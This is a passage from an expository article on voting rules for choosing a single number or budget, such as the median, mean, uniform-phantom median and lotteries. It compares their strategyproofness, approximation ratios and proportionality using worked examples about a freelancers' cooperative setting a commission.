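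Members also need to know the total of the other reports to choose their own best report. If the freelancer at 24 reports 44 because they assume the others are honest, but the others report 0, 0, 0 and 100, the commission is 28.8. In one of Puppe and Rollmann's sets of preferences, two of the five participants had to support a project other than their favourite to play the predicted equilibrium, and only 11 percent of reports matched the prediction.

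Even if everyone exaggerates perfectly, the result depends on which reports the group allows, so whoever designs the form has some control over it. A limit of 50 percent would not affect the freelancers' honest mean, but it would move the phantoms to 10, 20, 30 and 40 and lower the equilibrium commission from 24 to 20. A limit of 40 would lower it to 16. If the five numbers were instead annual fees in euros with no upper limit, the member who wants a fee of 40 euros could get it by reporting 200, because the others cannot report less than 0.

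A well-informed designer could use that control to the group's benefit. Renault and Trannoy suggest limiting the permitted votes when the average peak is likely to be near one end of the scale. Rosar's *Continuous decisions by a committee* (2015) studies members whose private information may also matter to the others. If that information is uniformly distributed and the designer chooses the best set of permitted reports, the mean gives higher total welfare than the median, whatever the number of members and however much their preferences depend on each other's information. But the right limits depend on how the members' information is distributed, and if a group sets them badly, the mean is no longer guaranteed to do better than the median.

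A group that accepts the equilibrium outcome can also get it directly, by collecting honest proposals and applying the uniform-phantom median. Members would not have to guess what the others will write. The range would still matter because it determines the phantoms, but members could see and debate the phantoms before voting. Yamamura's worry about bad equilibria applies to this rule too. Puppe and Rollmann looked for such equilibria under the normalised median and concluded that they seem to play no role in practice.

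## How far from the best compromise must a strategyproof rule fall?

Suppose the freelancers consider the mid-range the fairest commission because it minimises the largest distance between the commission and anyone's preferred value, but they also want nobody to gain by misreporting. No rule meets both aims, so it helps to know how much larger that distance must be under a strategyproof rule.

Economists had mostly judged outcomes by yes-or-no properties such as Pareto efficiency. In *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013) proposed measuring how far a rule can fall from the best outcome. They start with a quantity the group wants to minimise, such as the largest distance between the outcome and any member's proposal. For each list of proposals, they divide the value of this quantity at the rule's outcome by the lowest value that any outcome could achieve.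 The rule's approximation ratio is the highest value this fraction can take over all possible lists. A rule with a ratio of 1 always finds the best outcome, and a ratio of 2 means that the quantity never exceeds twice its minimum.

The title includes "without money" because payments would remove the conflict. The cooperative could use the mid-range and charge each member for how far their proposal moves it. The freelancer at 40 moves it from 17 to 25 and would pay the equivalent of 8 points. If they exaggerated, they would pay exactly as much for any further gain as it was worth to them. Procaccia and Tennenholtz note that ethical or legal objections often rule out such payments, for example in political decisions.

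### The median's guarantee

In *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location*, Itai Feigenbaum, Jay Sethuraman and Chun Ye showed that for L_p social costs, with any p from 1 upwards, the median's ratio is at most 2^(1−1/p). They also showed that no deterministic (non-random) strategyproof rule has a lower ratio. The bound is 1 for p = 1, about 1.41 for p = 2, about 1.59 for p = 3, and 2 for p = ∞.

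The proof pairs the lowest proposal with the highest, the second-lowest with the second-highest, and so on. The median m lies between the two proposals in every pair. Let a and b be the proposals in one pair, with b − a = D, and let x be any other outcome. Chan and colleagues give a short version of the argument, which comes down to two inequalities:

(m − a)^p + (b − m)^p ≤ D^p

|x − a|^p + |x − b|^p ≥ 2(D/2)^p = D^p / 2^(p−1).

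The first inequality holds because the two distances on the left add up to D, and the p-th powers of the parts never add up to more than the p-th power of the whole. The second holds because the distances from x add up to at least D, and the sum of their p-th powers is smallest when each is D/2. Each pair therefore contributes at most 2^(p−1) times as much at m as at x. The same bound holds for the total, since the middle member of an odd group contributes nothing at the median. Taking the p-th root turns 2^(p−1) into 2^(1−1/p).

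For p = ∞, the largest distance from the median to any proposal is at most the whole spread of the proposals. The mid-range achieves the minimum, half the spread, so the median's largest distance is at most twice the minimum. Every other value between the lowest and highest proposals has the same guarantee. Procaccia and Tennenholtz get their ratio of 2 by always choosing the lowest proposal, so this criterion gives a group no reason to prefer the median to that rule.

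No deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio below 2^(1−1/p) when p is above 1. Suppose two members propose 0 and 1. Each proposal has an L_p distance of 1 from the pair, while the midpoint, which is the best compromise, has a distance of 2^(1/p−1), so choosing either proposal gives a ratio of exactly 2^(1−1/p). Values outside the interval are worse. A rule with a lower ratio must therefore choose some y strictly between 0 and 1. If the proposals are instead 0 and y, the same reasoning forces the rule to choose a value strictly below y. A member whose true peak is y could then propose 1 and get y exactly, so the rule is not strategyproof.

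Moulin's theorem leads to the same conclusion for efficient, anonymous rules. With two members, such a rule takes the median of their proposals and one phantom. If both proposals lie on the same side of the phantom, the outcome is one of them, however far apart they are.

### How loose the worst case is

The table compares the worst case with the ratios for particular lists of proposals:

| p | 1 | 2 | 3 | ∞ |
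|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, worst case over all groups | 1 | 1.41 | 1.59 | 2 |
| Median, three members at 0 and two at 100 | 1 | 1.29 | 1.49 | 2 |
| Median, the freelancers | 1 | 1.14 | 1.27 | 1.73 |
| Uniform-phantom median, the freelancers | 1.24 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.07 |

For finite p above 1, the median does worst when the group splits into two equal camps and the rule must pick one of them. An odd group cannot split equally. For p = 2 and an odd number n of members, the ratio never exceeds √(2n/(n + 1)) (about 1.29 for five members), because at most (n − 1)/2 members can lie on either side of the median and pull the mean towards them.

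The freelancers' ratio is well below even that limit. Their sum of squared distances is 796 at the median and 616 at the mean, and the ratio of the square roots is 1.14. The loss is much larger if they care only about the largest distance.

The uniform-phantom median gives the freelancers 24 percent and beats the ordinary median for every p in the table except 1, but it is not safer in general. If four members want 0 and one wants 20, it chooses 20, and its ratio for p = 2 is 2.24, compared with 1.12 for the ordinary median.

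### What a lottery can gain

The lower bound of 2^(1−1/p) does not apply to rules that use chance. Procaccia and Tennenholtz's Left-Right-Middle rule chooses the lowest and highest proposals with probability 1/4 each and the mid-range with probability 1/2. If the spread of the proposals is D, the expected largest distance is 3D/4 and the smallest possible is D/2, so the ratio is 3/2 for every list. For the freelancers, the expected largest distance is 22.5 points, compared with 26 under the median.

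The rule is strategyproof if members judge a lottery by their expected distance from the outcome. If the freelancer at 40 proposes 50, the mid-range moves 5 points closer to them, which reduces their expected distance by 2.5 points. But the highest proposal is now 10 points above the value they prefer, and the rule chooses it a quarter of the time, which adds the 2.5 points back.

No strategyproof lottery has a ratio below 3/2 for the largest distance. If two members propose 0 and 1, their expected distances from the outcome add up to at least 1, so one of them, say the member at 1, expects a distance of at least 1/2. Strategyproofness requires that this member not gain by proposing 2 instead, so when the proposals are 0 and 2, the outcome must be at least 1/2 away from 1 on average. The largest distance from 0 and 2 is 1 plus the outcome's distance from 1, so it averages at least 3/2, while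 its smallest possible value is 1.

*Strategyproof Location on a Network and the mini-Sum-of-Squares Objective* (Feldman and Wilf, 2011) gives a rule for squared distances that chooses the mean with probability 1/2 and otherwise picks a random member's proposal. The same kind of balance keeps members honest. If the freelancer at 24 proposes 44, the mean moves from 20 to 24, which brings the outcome 2 points closer to their peak on average. But there is a one-in-ten chance that the rule picks their false proposal, 20 points from their peak, and this cancels the gain. The expected sum of squares is exactly 1.5 times the minimum for every list, and no strategyproof lottery guarantees a lower ratio. If the group uses the square root of the sum of squares instead, the ratio is at most (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.21.

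This lottery would be a poor choice for the freelancers, because its expected sum of squares is 924, while the median's is 796. In a group of three, the median's sum of squares is never more than 1.5 times the minimum, so the lottery does no better than the median on any list.

Early evidence suggested that lotteries would not help for larger values of p. Feigenbaum and colleagues studied lotteries that assign fixed probabilities to the L_p outcome, each member's proposal and each order statistic. They found that, for any integer p above 2, no strategyproof lottery of this kind has a ratio below the median's. To deter members from moving the L_p outcome in their favour, the rule must choose individual proposals so often that the probability left for the L_p outcome falls to zero as the group grows.

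But it falls slowly. When p = 3, the inequality in their proof still allows a probability of up to about 38 percent for 100 members and about 20 percent for a million. The result therefore doesn't show that such lotteries are useless in a committee.

Chan and colleagues found in 2026 that Feldman and Wilf's lottery has a lower ratio than the median for every finite p from 2 upwards. The lottery falls outside the earlier class because it uses the mean even when the cost is not based on squares. For p = 3, its ratio is at most 1.42, compared with the median's 1.59. The best possible ratio is unknown, but Feigenbaum and colleagues showed that no lottery that is independent of the scale's zero and unit can have a ratio below (1 + 2^(1−1/p))/2, which is 1.29 for p = 3.

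### What a lottery costs

A ratio based on expected cost leaves out what happens after the draw. Under Left-Right-Middle, the freelancers would have a one-in-four chance of a 10 percent commission and the same chance of a 40 percent one. If the draw produced 40 percent, four of the five would vote to replace it with 24 percent, so the group would have to commit in advance not to reopen the question.

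Lotteries also need a stronger assumption about preferences. The median is strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences, but these lotteries are strategyproof only if members care about expected distance. Suppose the freelancer at 24 minds a distance of 20 points four times as much as one of 10. Under Feldman and Wilf's lottery, this member does best by proposing about 27.3 instead of 24. If a group chose squared distances because it believes large distances hurt members disproportionately, and that belief is right, its members have a reason to misreport.

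### Choosing phantoms for a known distribution

The worst case may be a combination of proposals that almost never occurs. A group that knows roughly how its members' preferences are distributed can instead look for the rule with the lowest expected cost. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2013) do this in *Optimal Mechanism Design without Money* for members whose peaks are drawn independently from one known distribution. Their model covers squared distance, the cost that the mean minimises.

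Their formula for the phantoms follows from asking, for each value t, whether the outcome should be above t. A generalised median can take into account how many members propose more than t, but not how much more. Let c be the average peak among people who want t or less, and C the average among people who want more. If j of the n members propose t or less, the best estimate of the mean of all their peaks is

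(j·c + (n − j)·C)/n.

With squared distances, the outcome should be at or below t when this estimate is. That happens when j is at least n(C − t)/(C − c). To make the median behave this way, the group places

n(t − c)/(C − c)

phantoms at or below t, rounded down. The formula requires some regularity in the distribution, which the uniform and normal distributions both satisfy.

If every peak from 0 to 100 is equally likely, c is t/2 and C is (100 + t)/2, so the number of phantoms at or below t is nt/100, rounded down. For five members this puts phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80, which gives the uniform-phantom median. Its expected sum of squares is 6 percent above the minimum, compared with 14 percent for the ordinary median. If low rates are more likely, with the density falling linearly to zero at 100, the phantoms move to about 14, 30, 48 and 69. The freelancers would still get 24 percent.

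A committee can also reach this outcome by voting. In *Optimal Voting Rules*, Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2017) modify the sequential votes that many legislatures already use by giving different alternatives different majority thresholds. With phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80, the freelancers could consider rates from the lowest upwards and stop at the first with enough support, which would be 24. A rate below 20 would need all five members to want that rate or less, and a rate from 20 to just below 40 would need four.

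Gershkov and colleagues also show that their rule comes close to the true optimum in large groups. That is easy to achieve when peaks are drawn independently from a known distribution, because a large group can then predict their mean before anyone votes. If peaks are uniform from 0 to 100, a group of 101 members that always chose 50 would have an expected sum of squares only 1 percent above the minimum. We can infer little from the result about groups whose members influence one another or react to the same news, because their peaks are not independent.

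*Designing Optimal Mechanisms to Locate Facilities with Insufficient Capacity for Bayesian Agents* (2024) also found small average losses in simulations of a related problem, where the facility is too small to serve everyone. When the best order statistic was chosen for each distribution, the ratio based on expected welfare was at most 1.02, even in small groups.

The average-case approach makes better use of what a group knows, but its advantage depends on that knowledge being right. The rule that is optimal for uniform peaks does badly if four members want 0 and one wants 20, as in the example above.

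### What the ratio leaves out

A rule's approximation ratio depends on which measure of loss the group regards as fair. The median's ratio is 1 for p = 1 and 2 for p = ∞, and the theorem does not determine which value of p a group should use.

Recent work shows that this choice matters less for the median. Hastings (2026), in *Strategic Facility Location with p-Norm Social Costs*, and Chan and colleagues show that the median gives at most twice the minimum under a much wider class of measures, namely any norm that treats members alike and never falls when a distance grows. Their results are for points in a plane, so they also cover points on a line. One such measure is the total distance of the two members furthest from the outcome. For the freelancers, this is 36 points at the median, and the minimum is 30. The guarantee does not cover a group that wants everyone to be equally far from the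 outcome, because moving the outcome away from a satisfied member can make the distances more equal.

The ratio also counts a point of distance as the same loss for every member. Suppose each point matters three times as much to the freelancer at 40 as to the others. The weighted total distance is then 94 at the median and 84 at a commission of 24, so the median no longer minimises it. If one member's losses can outweigh the others' by any factor, the median's ratio has no upper limit. Asking members how strongly they feel would not solve this. Gershkov and colleagues show that in their model an efficient, deterministic strategyproof rule cannot respond to how strongly members feel, so the group can take this into account only when it chooses the phantoms.

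## How much weight do minorities get, and can a strategyproof rule be proportional?

Even a group that cannot take account of how strongly its members feel can decide how much influence a minority should have. The rules differ most clearly when members propose only the two ends of the scale. Suppose a town must divide its school budget between two kinds of school. Of its voters, 80 percent want all the money to go to the first kind and 20 percent want it all to go to the second. If x is the second kind's share, the majority proposes 0 and the minority proposes 1. The earlier formula for two opposing blocks gives these results:

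| Rule | Outcome x | Majority voter's distance | Minority voter's distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median (p = 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| p = 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Mean (p = 2) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| p = 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Mid-range (p = ∞) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The majority outnumbers the minority four to one, and the mean divides the money in the same ratio. The L_p rule divides it sixteen to one with p = 1.5 and two to one with p = 3.

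Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, call a rule proportional if, whenever each voter wants the whole budget spent on a single item, every item's share of the budget equals the share of voters who chose it. On a single scale from 0 to 1, if all proposals are 0 or 1, the outcome must be the share of members who propose 1. The mean is the only L_p rule that is proportional.

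### Majority rule and equal shares

Majority rule supports the median's answer, 0. Any other division makes four voters worse off for each one it helps, and 0 gives the lowest average distance. But the minority pays taxes and gets nothing for them. *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003) raises this objection with the example of a vote between Arabic and Hebrew schools. The objection is most serious where the same two camps face each other on every issue, because the same side then always loses. With more than two camps, the result can be even stranger. Freeman and colleagues imagine that each family wants all the education money to go to its own neighbourhood school. Minimising the total distance would then give everything to the most populous district.

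The mean gives each voter control of an equal part of the budget. If everyone pays the same tax, the minority's schools receive exactly what the minority paid in. This argument is weaker when the number is not an amount of money. Suppose the same voters were setting a meeting time, and 80 percent wanted 9:00 and 20 percent wanted 17:00. The mean would be 10:36, which suits nobody, and it is hard to see how the minority has received its fifth.

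Values of p above 2 give small minorities more than their share. At p = 3, the 20 percent get what a proportional rule would give a third of the voters. A group might want this if it thinks small minorities need extra protection, but that aim is not enough to decide between p = 3 and p = 4.

### Does the mid-range protect minorities?

The mid-range suits a group that judges an outcome by its worst-off member, because it minimises the largest distance between the outcome and any member's preferred value. It also ignores how many members prefer each value. This can be an advantage, for example when two communities have agreed to decide as equals, because neither gains by registering more voters.

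But because the mid-range ignores how many voters propose each value, the minority would still get half the budget if it shrank from 20 percent of the voters to a single person. Two voters, one at each end, can settle the result for everyone. This can harm other minorities. Suppose that out of 100 voters, 60 propose 0, 39 propose 0.2 and one proposes 1. The median is 0, the mean is 0.088 and the mid-range is 0.5. The 39 voters are 0.2 from the median but 0.3 from the mid-range, so they are worse off under the mid-range, which is meant to protect minorities, than under majority rule.

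*Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location* (Aziz, Lam and colleagues, 2021) compares rules by a series of fairness requirements. The mid-range meets only two of the weakest, which are unanimity and a guarantee that no member is further from the outcome than 1 − 1/n of the scale. It fails every requirement that takes group size into account. Members can also gain by misreporting, so the two who determine the outcome may not be the ones with the most extreme preferences.

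### A rule that is proportional and strategyproof

The uniform-phantom median is proportional and strategyproof, whereas the mean is proportional but members can gain by exaggerating. The median's grading curve is a straight line, so its outcome is the point where x, rising from 0, crosses the share of members who propose at least x.

If five members propose 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, the share drops to 0.4 as soon as x leaves 0 and stays there until x reaches 1. The two cross at 0.4, which is the share of members who proposed 1. For the five freelancers, the share falls in steps:

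| Commission x (percent) | 0 to 10 | Above 10, to 12 | Above 12, to 14 | Above 14, to 24 | Above 24, to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members proposing at least x (percent) | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The share falls from 40 to 20 percent just above 24, so the commission is 24 percent.

Under this rule, a commission of x percent needs the support of at least x percent of the members. A group with a share s of the members can always keep the outcome at s or higher by proposing 1, or at 1 − s or lower by proposing 0. For example, one freelancer in five can keep the commission from falling below 20 percent but cannot raise it above 20 percent alone.

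According to *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, Andrew Jennings first proposed the rule, as the "linear median", in a 2010 doctoral thesis. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016) arrived at it independently in *Truthful Univariate Estimators* while looking for strategyproof estimators that do better than the median.

### Why there is only one such rule

Freeman and colleagues prove that the uniform-phantom median is the only anonymous, continuous, proportional and strategyproof rule for choosing a single number. The proof uses Moulin's formula, in which the phantom αₖ is the outcome when k members propose 1 and the rest propose 0. Proportionality requires that outcome to be k/n, which determines every phantom.

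The theorem does not need to assume anonymity. A proportional rule already treats members alike when they all propose 0 or 1, and a strategyproof rule's outcomes on those lists determine its outcomes on all others. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* also drops the continuity assumption. It attributes this to letting the number of members vary, but it also proves that strategyproofness implies continuity for a group of fixed size. Aziz and colleagues point out that the difference actually comes from which preferences are allowed. Proportionality and strategyproofness are enough if members may have any single-peaked preferences, but if members always prefer the nearer of two values, the theorem also needs either continuity or unanimity.

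To see why, suppose the freelancers use the uniform-phantom median but move any result between 22 and 28 percent to the nearer of those two values. This rule is strategyproof for members who prefer values nearer their own. It is also proportional, because when everyone proposes 0 or 100 the result is a multiple of 20 and never falls between 22 and 28. But if all five want 24 percent, the result is 22.

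Proportionality can lower the group's total satisfaction. Aziz and colleagues place positions on a scale from 0 to 1 and count a member's satisfaction as 1 minus their distance from the outcome. In the town, total satisfaction per 100 voters is 80 under the median and 68 under any proportional rule. In large groups, the worst case for a proportional rule is a minority of about 29 percent, where the median's total is 1.21 times as high. The uniform-phantom median never does worse than this, and no proportional rule, even one that rewards misreporting, has a better guarantee. By this measure, requiring a proportional rule to be strategyproof as well does not make the worst case any worse.

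### How far the outcome can be from the mean

Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that proportionality is a fairly weak requirement, because it covers only lists in which everyone proposes one end of the scale or the other. Suppose half the members propose 1 and the other half propose 0.5. Everybody proposes at least 0.5, but only half propose more, so the uniform-phantom median is 0.5, the same as if the members at 1 had also proposed 0.5. The mean is 0.75.

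This is the largest gap possible. Let x be the uniform-phantom median. At least a share x of the members propose x or more, so the mean is at least x². At most a share x propose more than x, so the mean is at most x + (1 − x)x. The mean therefore differs from x by at most x(1 − x), which is never above 1/4. This limit is smaller when the outcome is near an end of the scale. For example, an outcome of 0.1 is always within 0.09 of the mean.

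Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas (2022), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees*, prove this bound and show that no deterministic strategyproof rule has a lower one. (They state it as 1/2 because they add the errors for both items in a two-item budget.) Suppose two members propose 0 and 1 and the outcome is x. If the first member's true peak were x, they could get exactly x by proposing 0, so a strategyproof rule must also give x when they propose x. The proposals are then x and 1, and the outcome is (1 − x)/2 below their mean. By the same argument, the rule must give x for the proposals 0 and x, which is x/2 above their mean. The two gaps add up to 1/2, so at least one is 1/4 or more.

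The ordinary median can be almost half the scale away from the mean when a large group splits nearly evenly between the two ends. For the freelancers, the uniform-phantom median is 4 points from the mean and the ordinary median is 6.

A group might want proportional influence between any two positions, not only between the ends. If half the members propose 0.5 and half propose 1, the outcome should then be 0.75. No deterministic strategyproof rule can do this, because with two members such a rule would have to be the mean, which is not strategyproof.

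A lottery can be both strategyproof and proportional on average. *Random Rank* (2022) studies a rule that draws a number k from 1 to n, with equal chances, and adopts the k-th smallest proposal. Each possible draw gives an order statistic, so nobody can gain by misreporting even if they know the draw in advance. The expected outcome is always the mean of the proposals. The paper proves that this is the only lottery over anonymous strategyproof rules that is proportional in expectation between any two positions. For the freelancers, the expected commission is 20 percent, but the actual commission would be 10, 12, 14, 24 or 40 percent, each with a one in five chance. The minority gets a fair chance of winning, but the commission adopted is still exactly what one member proposed.

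### Groups that nearly agree

Members of a minority rarely propose exactly the same value, so Aziz and colleagues also define fairness for groups whose proposals are close together. Take any group with a share s of the members, and let r be the distance between its lowest and highest proposals. Their requirement, proportional fairness, is that no member of the group ends up further from the outcome than

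1 − s + r.

Larger groups and groups that agree more closely get a stronger guarantee. If r is 0 and the group includes every member, the outcome must be exactly what they all proposed.

In one of their examples, six members propose 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.8 and 1. The four at 0 are two thirds of the membership and agree completely, so the outcome must be within 1/3 of 0. The member at 1 is a group of one, so the outcome must also be within 5/6 of 1, which means it must be at least 1/6. The median, 0, is too low and the mid-range, 0.5, is too high. The mean, 0.3, and the uniform-phantom median, 1/3, both satisfy the requirement.

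The uniform-phantom median always meets this guarantee, and it is the only strategyproof rule that does. Its own bound is slightly better than the formula requires, since no member of the group is ever further from the outcome x than the larger of 1 − s and r. If x is below everyone in the group, a share of at least s proposes more than x. Under this rule, at most a share x can propose more than x, so x is at least s and no member is more than 1 − s away. By symmetry, the same bound holds if x is above everyone in the group. If x lies within the group's range, no member is more than r away.

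This guarantee gives small groups little protection. One member in five can count only on an outcome within 80 percent of the scale's length from their proposal. The guarantee also depends on the length of the scale, even if all the proposals lie close together. In the earlier example, where four members want 0 and one wants 20, the outcome is 20, exactly what the single member wants. Aziz and colleagues consider a stronger requirement that replaces the length of the scale with the distance between the lowest and highest proposals. Here it would keep the outcome within 4 points of the four members at 0. The uniform-phantom median does not meet this requirement, so no strategyproof rule can. The cooperative could get the same result by limiting the scale to 0 to 20 percent, which would move the phantoms to 4, 8, 12 and 16 and the commission to 4. But it would have to set the limit before seeing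 the proposals, because otherwise members could influence the limit through their proposals.

### When leaving majority rule helps a minority

Renault and Trannoy ask when a minority benefits if a group replaces the median with the mean and everyone votes strategically. When members have equal weight, strategic voting under the mean produces the uniform-phantom median, so their findings apply to that rule too.

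They define a minority as the members whose peaks lie beyond some point on one side of the median. If that is the upper side, the change protects the minority when it moves the outcome up, but not past the minority's own median peak. They set this limit because, if a majority of the minority is better off, people who call for secession or unrest will find less support.

If the minority's weight W, its share of the total vote, lies between the old outcome m and the minority's median peak b, then the new outcome is above m and no higher than b. If the new outcome were m or lower, every minority member would want more and would vote 1. The average would then be at least W, which is impossible because W is above m. If the new outcome were above b, only members who wanted at least that much would vote for more than 0. They would all belong to the minority, so the average could not exceed W, which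 is impossible because W is below b.

For example, suppose 70 of 100 voters want 0.1 and 30 want 0.6. The median is 0.1, the minority's weight is 0.3 and its median peak is 0.6, so the change raises the outcome from 0.1 to 0.3. If instead 40 voters want 0.2, 40 want 0.7 and 20 want 1, the change lowers the outcome from the median of 0.7 to 0.6, which is worse for the 20 voters at 1. With equal weights, the new outcome is never further from the middle of the scale than the old one. The change therefore helps a minority when the majority's choice is extreme and the minority is on the side of it nearer the middle, but it can hurt a minority that is more extreme than the majority.

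Unequal weights can also work against a minority. In Ontario, households could direct their property taxes to Catholic or public schools, so wealthier households had more weight. If everyone had paid the same tax, the system would have served Catholics better than a majority vote. But Catholics were poorer than average, and Renault and Trannoy conclude that the system may have left them worse off.

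Limits on how low or high members can vote can correct some of these results. In the example where the outcome falls from 0.7 to 0.6, a minimum vote of 0.25 would bring it back to 0.7. Under the median, a minimum would have no effect unless it were above 0.7. A maximum vote stops a few extreme members from pulling the outcome past the rest of their own minority. Either kind of limit rules out some outcomes even when every member wants them.

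Renault and Trannoy also apply their condition to a 1992 dispute over how much of the European budget should go to poorer regions. The five countries that stood to gain held 31 of the 76 votes in the Council, or 40.8 percent. If votes can range from 0 to 1 percent of the member states' combined GDP, the minority's weight corresponds to 0.41 percent. The governments settled on about 0.4 percent, which Renault and Trannoy see as support for the idea that average voting resembles a negotiated compromise. The match is weak evidence, because they concede that they had no clear basis for choosing the upper limit, and a limit of 2 percent would give 0.82 percent.

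## What changes when members propose several numbers or a whole budget?

A group often has to set several numbers at once, such as a commission, a joining fee and an advertising budget. The simplest method is to apply a one-number rule to each item separately. However, the results may contradict each other, and attempts to fix this can give members new ways to gain by misreporting.

### Numbers linked by a formula

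Dietrich and List give an example in which three experts estimate a country's productivity (GDP per worker), employment and GDP. GDP must equal productivity times employment, and each expert's own estimates meet this condition.

| | Productivity (thousand euros) | Employment (million workers) | GDP (billion euros) | Productivity × employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
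| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 | 2,756 |
| Mean | 103 | 30 | 3,016 | 3,090 |

Neither the medians nor the means meet it. For the means, the gap of 74 billion euros is the covariance between the productivity and employment estimates. The mean GDP estimate falls below the product of the other two means because the experts who expect higher productivity expect fewer workers.

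Dietrich and List prove that no rule can meet six requirements together if some combination of three or more values is impossible but becomes possible when any one of them is left open. A productivity of 106,000 euros, 26 million workers and a GDP of 2,900 billion euros is one such combination. Three of the requirements appeared earlier: anonymity, pairwise neutrality and reinforcement monotonicity. The others are universality (the rule accepts every list of consistent proposals), consistency (the outcome respects the links between the items) and independence (the outcome for each item depends only on the proposals for that item).

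| Rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Median of each item | Consistency |
| Mean of each item | Consistency, reinforcement monotonicity |
| Another order statistic of each item | Consistency, pairwise neutrality |
| Consistent set of values with the smallest total distance to the proposals | Independence |
| Most frequently proposed full set of values | Independence |
| Dictatorship | Anonymity |

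A universal rule that drops independence is manipulable, even though independence looks like the easiest requirement to drop, since the experts' views on productivity and employment are surely relevant to their joint estimate of GDP. Dietrich and List call a rule manipulable if a member can ever move the outcome on some item towards their own value by misreporting, on that item or any other. In a second theorem, they prove that a universal rule can be non-manipulable only if it satisfies both independence and reinforcement monotonicity. It follows that, when three or more numbers are linked in this way, no non-manipulable rule is universal, consistent, anonymous and pairwise neutral.

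One solution is to vote only on some of the items, the "premises", and calculate the rest. If the experts take the medians for productivity and employment, the calculated GDP is 2,756 billion euros. Nobody can manipulate the premises, but an expert can sometimes manipulate the calculated item. Expert 1, who expects a GDP of 2,900 billion, could get that result by raising their employment estimate from 25 million to about 27.4 million. The result also depends on which items are premises. If the experts vote on productivity and GDP instead, the calculated employment is 27.4 million, compared with a median of 26 million. Dietrich and List think the method works best where some variables clearly determine the others, which is often not true of an economy or a climate system.

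Another way to avoid inconsistent medians is to use the median only when the proposals have a suitable pattern. Suppose that, for any two members, one proposes at least as much as the other on every item. The same member is then in the middle on every item, so the medians are that member's proposals and must be consistent. More generally, it is enough if the members can be ordered so that each item only rises or only falls from first to last. The experts' proposals almost fit this pattern. In the order 2, 3, 1, productivity rises and employment falls, but GDP falls and then rises. A group can't count on its members' views having this pattern.

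The mean does better than the median when a linear equation links the numbers. For example, if every member's shares add up to 100 percent, the mean shares do too, but the median shares may not. If three members each want to spend the whole budget on a different item, each item gets zero from two of the three, so all three medians are zero and the group spends nothing.

### Points on a map

Even when the numbers aren't linked, a group has to decide whether to treat them separately or together. Suppose three freelancers are choosing where to rent a workshop. They propose the points (0, 0), (20, 0) and (20, 10) on a map marked in kilometres. The median of each coordinate gives (20, 0). The geometric median, which minimises the total straight-line distance to the proposals, is about (17.5, 3.0). The mean is (13.3, 3.3). The total distances for these three locations are 30.0, 29.1 and 30.6 kilometres,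 respectively.

The item-by-item median is strategyproof if preferences are separable, meaning that a member's favourite value for one item doesn't depend on the values of the others. Preferences based on straight-line distance from a favourite point are separable, since moving closer along one axis always helps. Many real preferences are not separable, such as those of a member who wants a high fee if it pays for long opening hours but a low fee otherwise. If the other members' proposals already fix the median for opening hours at a low value, this member does better by proposing a low fee than by proposing their favourite combination. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2024) cites a theorem by Lin Zhou that if members may have any continuous, convex preferences over several numbers, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships and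 rules whose outcomes all lie on one line.

On a map, the item-by-item median depends on the direction of the axes. If the freelancers turned their map by 45 degrees, the outcome would move from (20, 0) to (15, 5). This problem does not arise for a fee and a number of opening hours, which have natural axes. The geometric median doesn't depend on the direction of the axes, but it needs a common unit, so expressing the fee in cents instead of euros could change the chosen opening hours. Neither turning the axes nor changing the units affects which outcome the mean selects.

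The loss from badly placed axes can be large. Suppose 50 members propose (10, 0), 50 propose (0, 10) and one proposes (0, 0). Both coordinates have a median of 0, so the outcome is (0, 0), at a total distance of 1,000 kilometres. The point (5, 5) has a total distance of 714 kilometres. As the two camps grow, the ratio of the first total to the second approaches √2, the worst case in a plane.

Chan and colleagues settled the worst case for the other L_p costs in 2026. The item-by-item median's ratio is √2 for p from 1 to 2 and 2^(1−1/p) for larger p, as Goel and Hann-Caruthers had conjectured. No deterministic, anonymous strategyproof rule has a lower one. The table compares it with the median on a line and with the guarantees for two lotteries, rounded and for large groups:

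| p | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median on a line | 1 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.59 | 2 |
| Item-by-item median in a plane | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.59 | 2 |
| Item-by-item median with randomly rotated axes | 1.27 | 1.35 | 1.41 | 1.59 | 2 |
| Mean half the time, otherwise a random member's proposal | 2 | 1.42 | 1.21 | 1.42 | 2 |

The second dimension therefore does not increase the worst-case loss when p is 2 or more. For lower p, a random rotation helps because no arrangement of members is bad for every direction of the axes. With the axes turned by 45 degrees, the two camps of 50 would get (5, 5). Members gain no new reason to misreport, because the rotation is independent of their proposals and straight-line distance is separable along any pair of perpendicular axes. The advantage disappears at p = 2 because, by Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distances along the two axes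 add up to the same total however the axes are turned.

With more than two dimensions, the item-by-item median's total distance is still at most about 1.55 times the minimum, a bound that Chan and colleagues credit to Gravin and Jia. But the median can be inefficient. If three members propose (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median is (0, 0, 0), which is 1 away from each proposal. All three would prefer the mean, which is about 0.82 away from each.

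### How open is the geometric median to manipulation?

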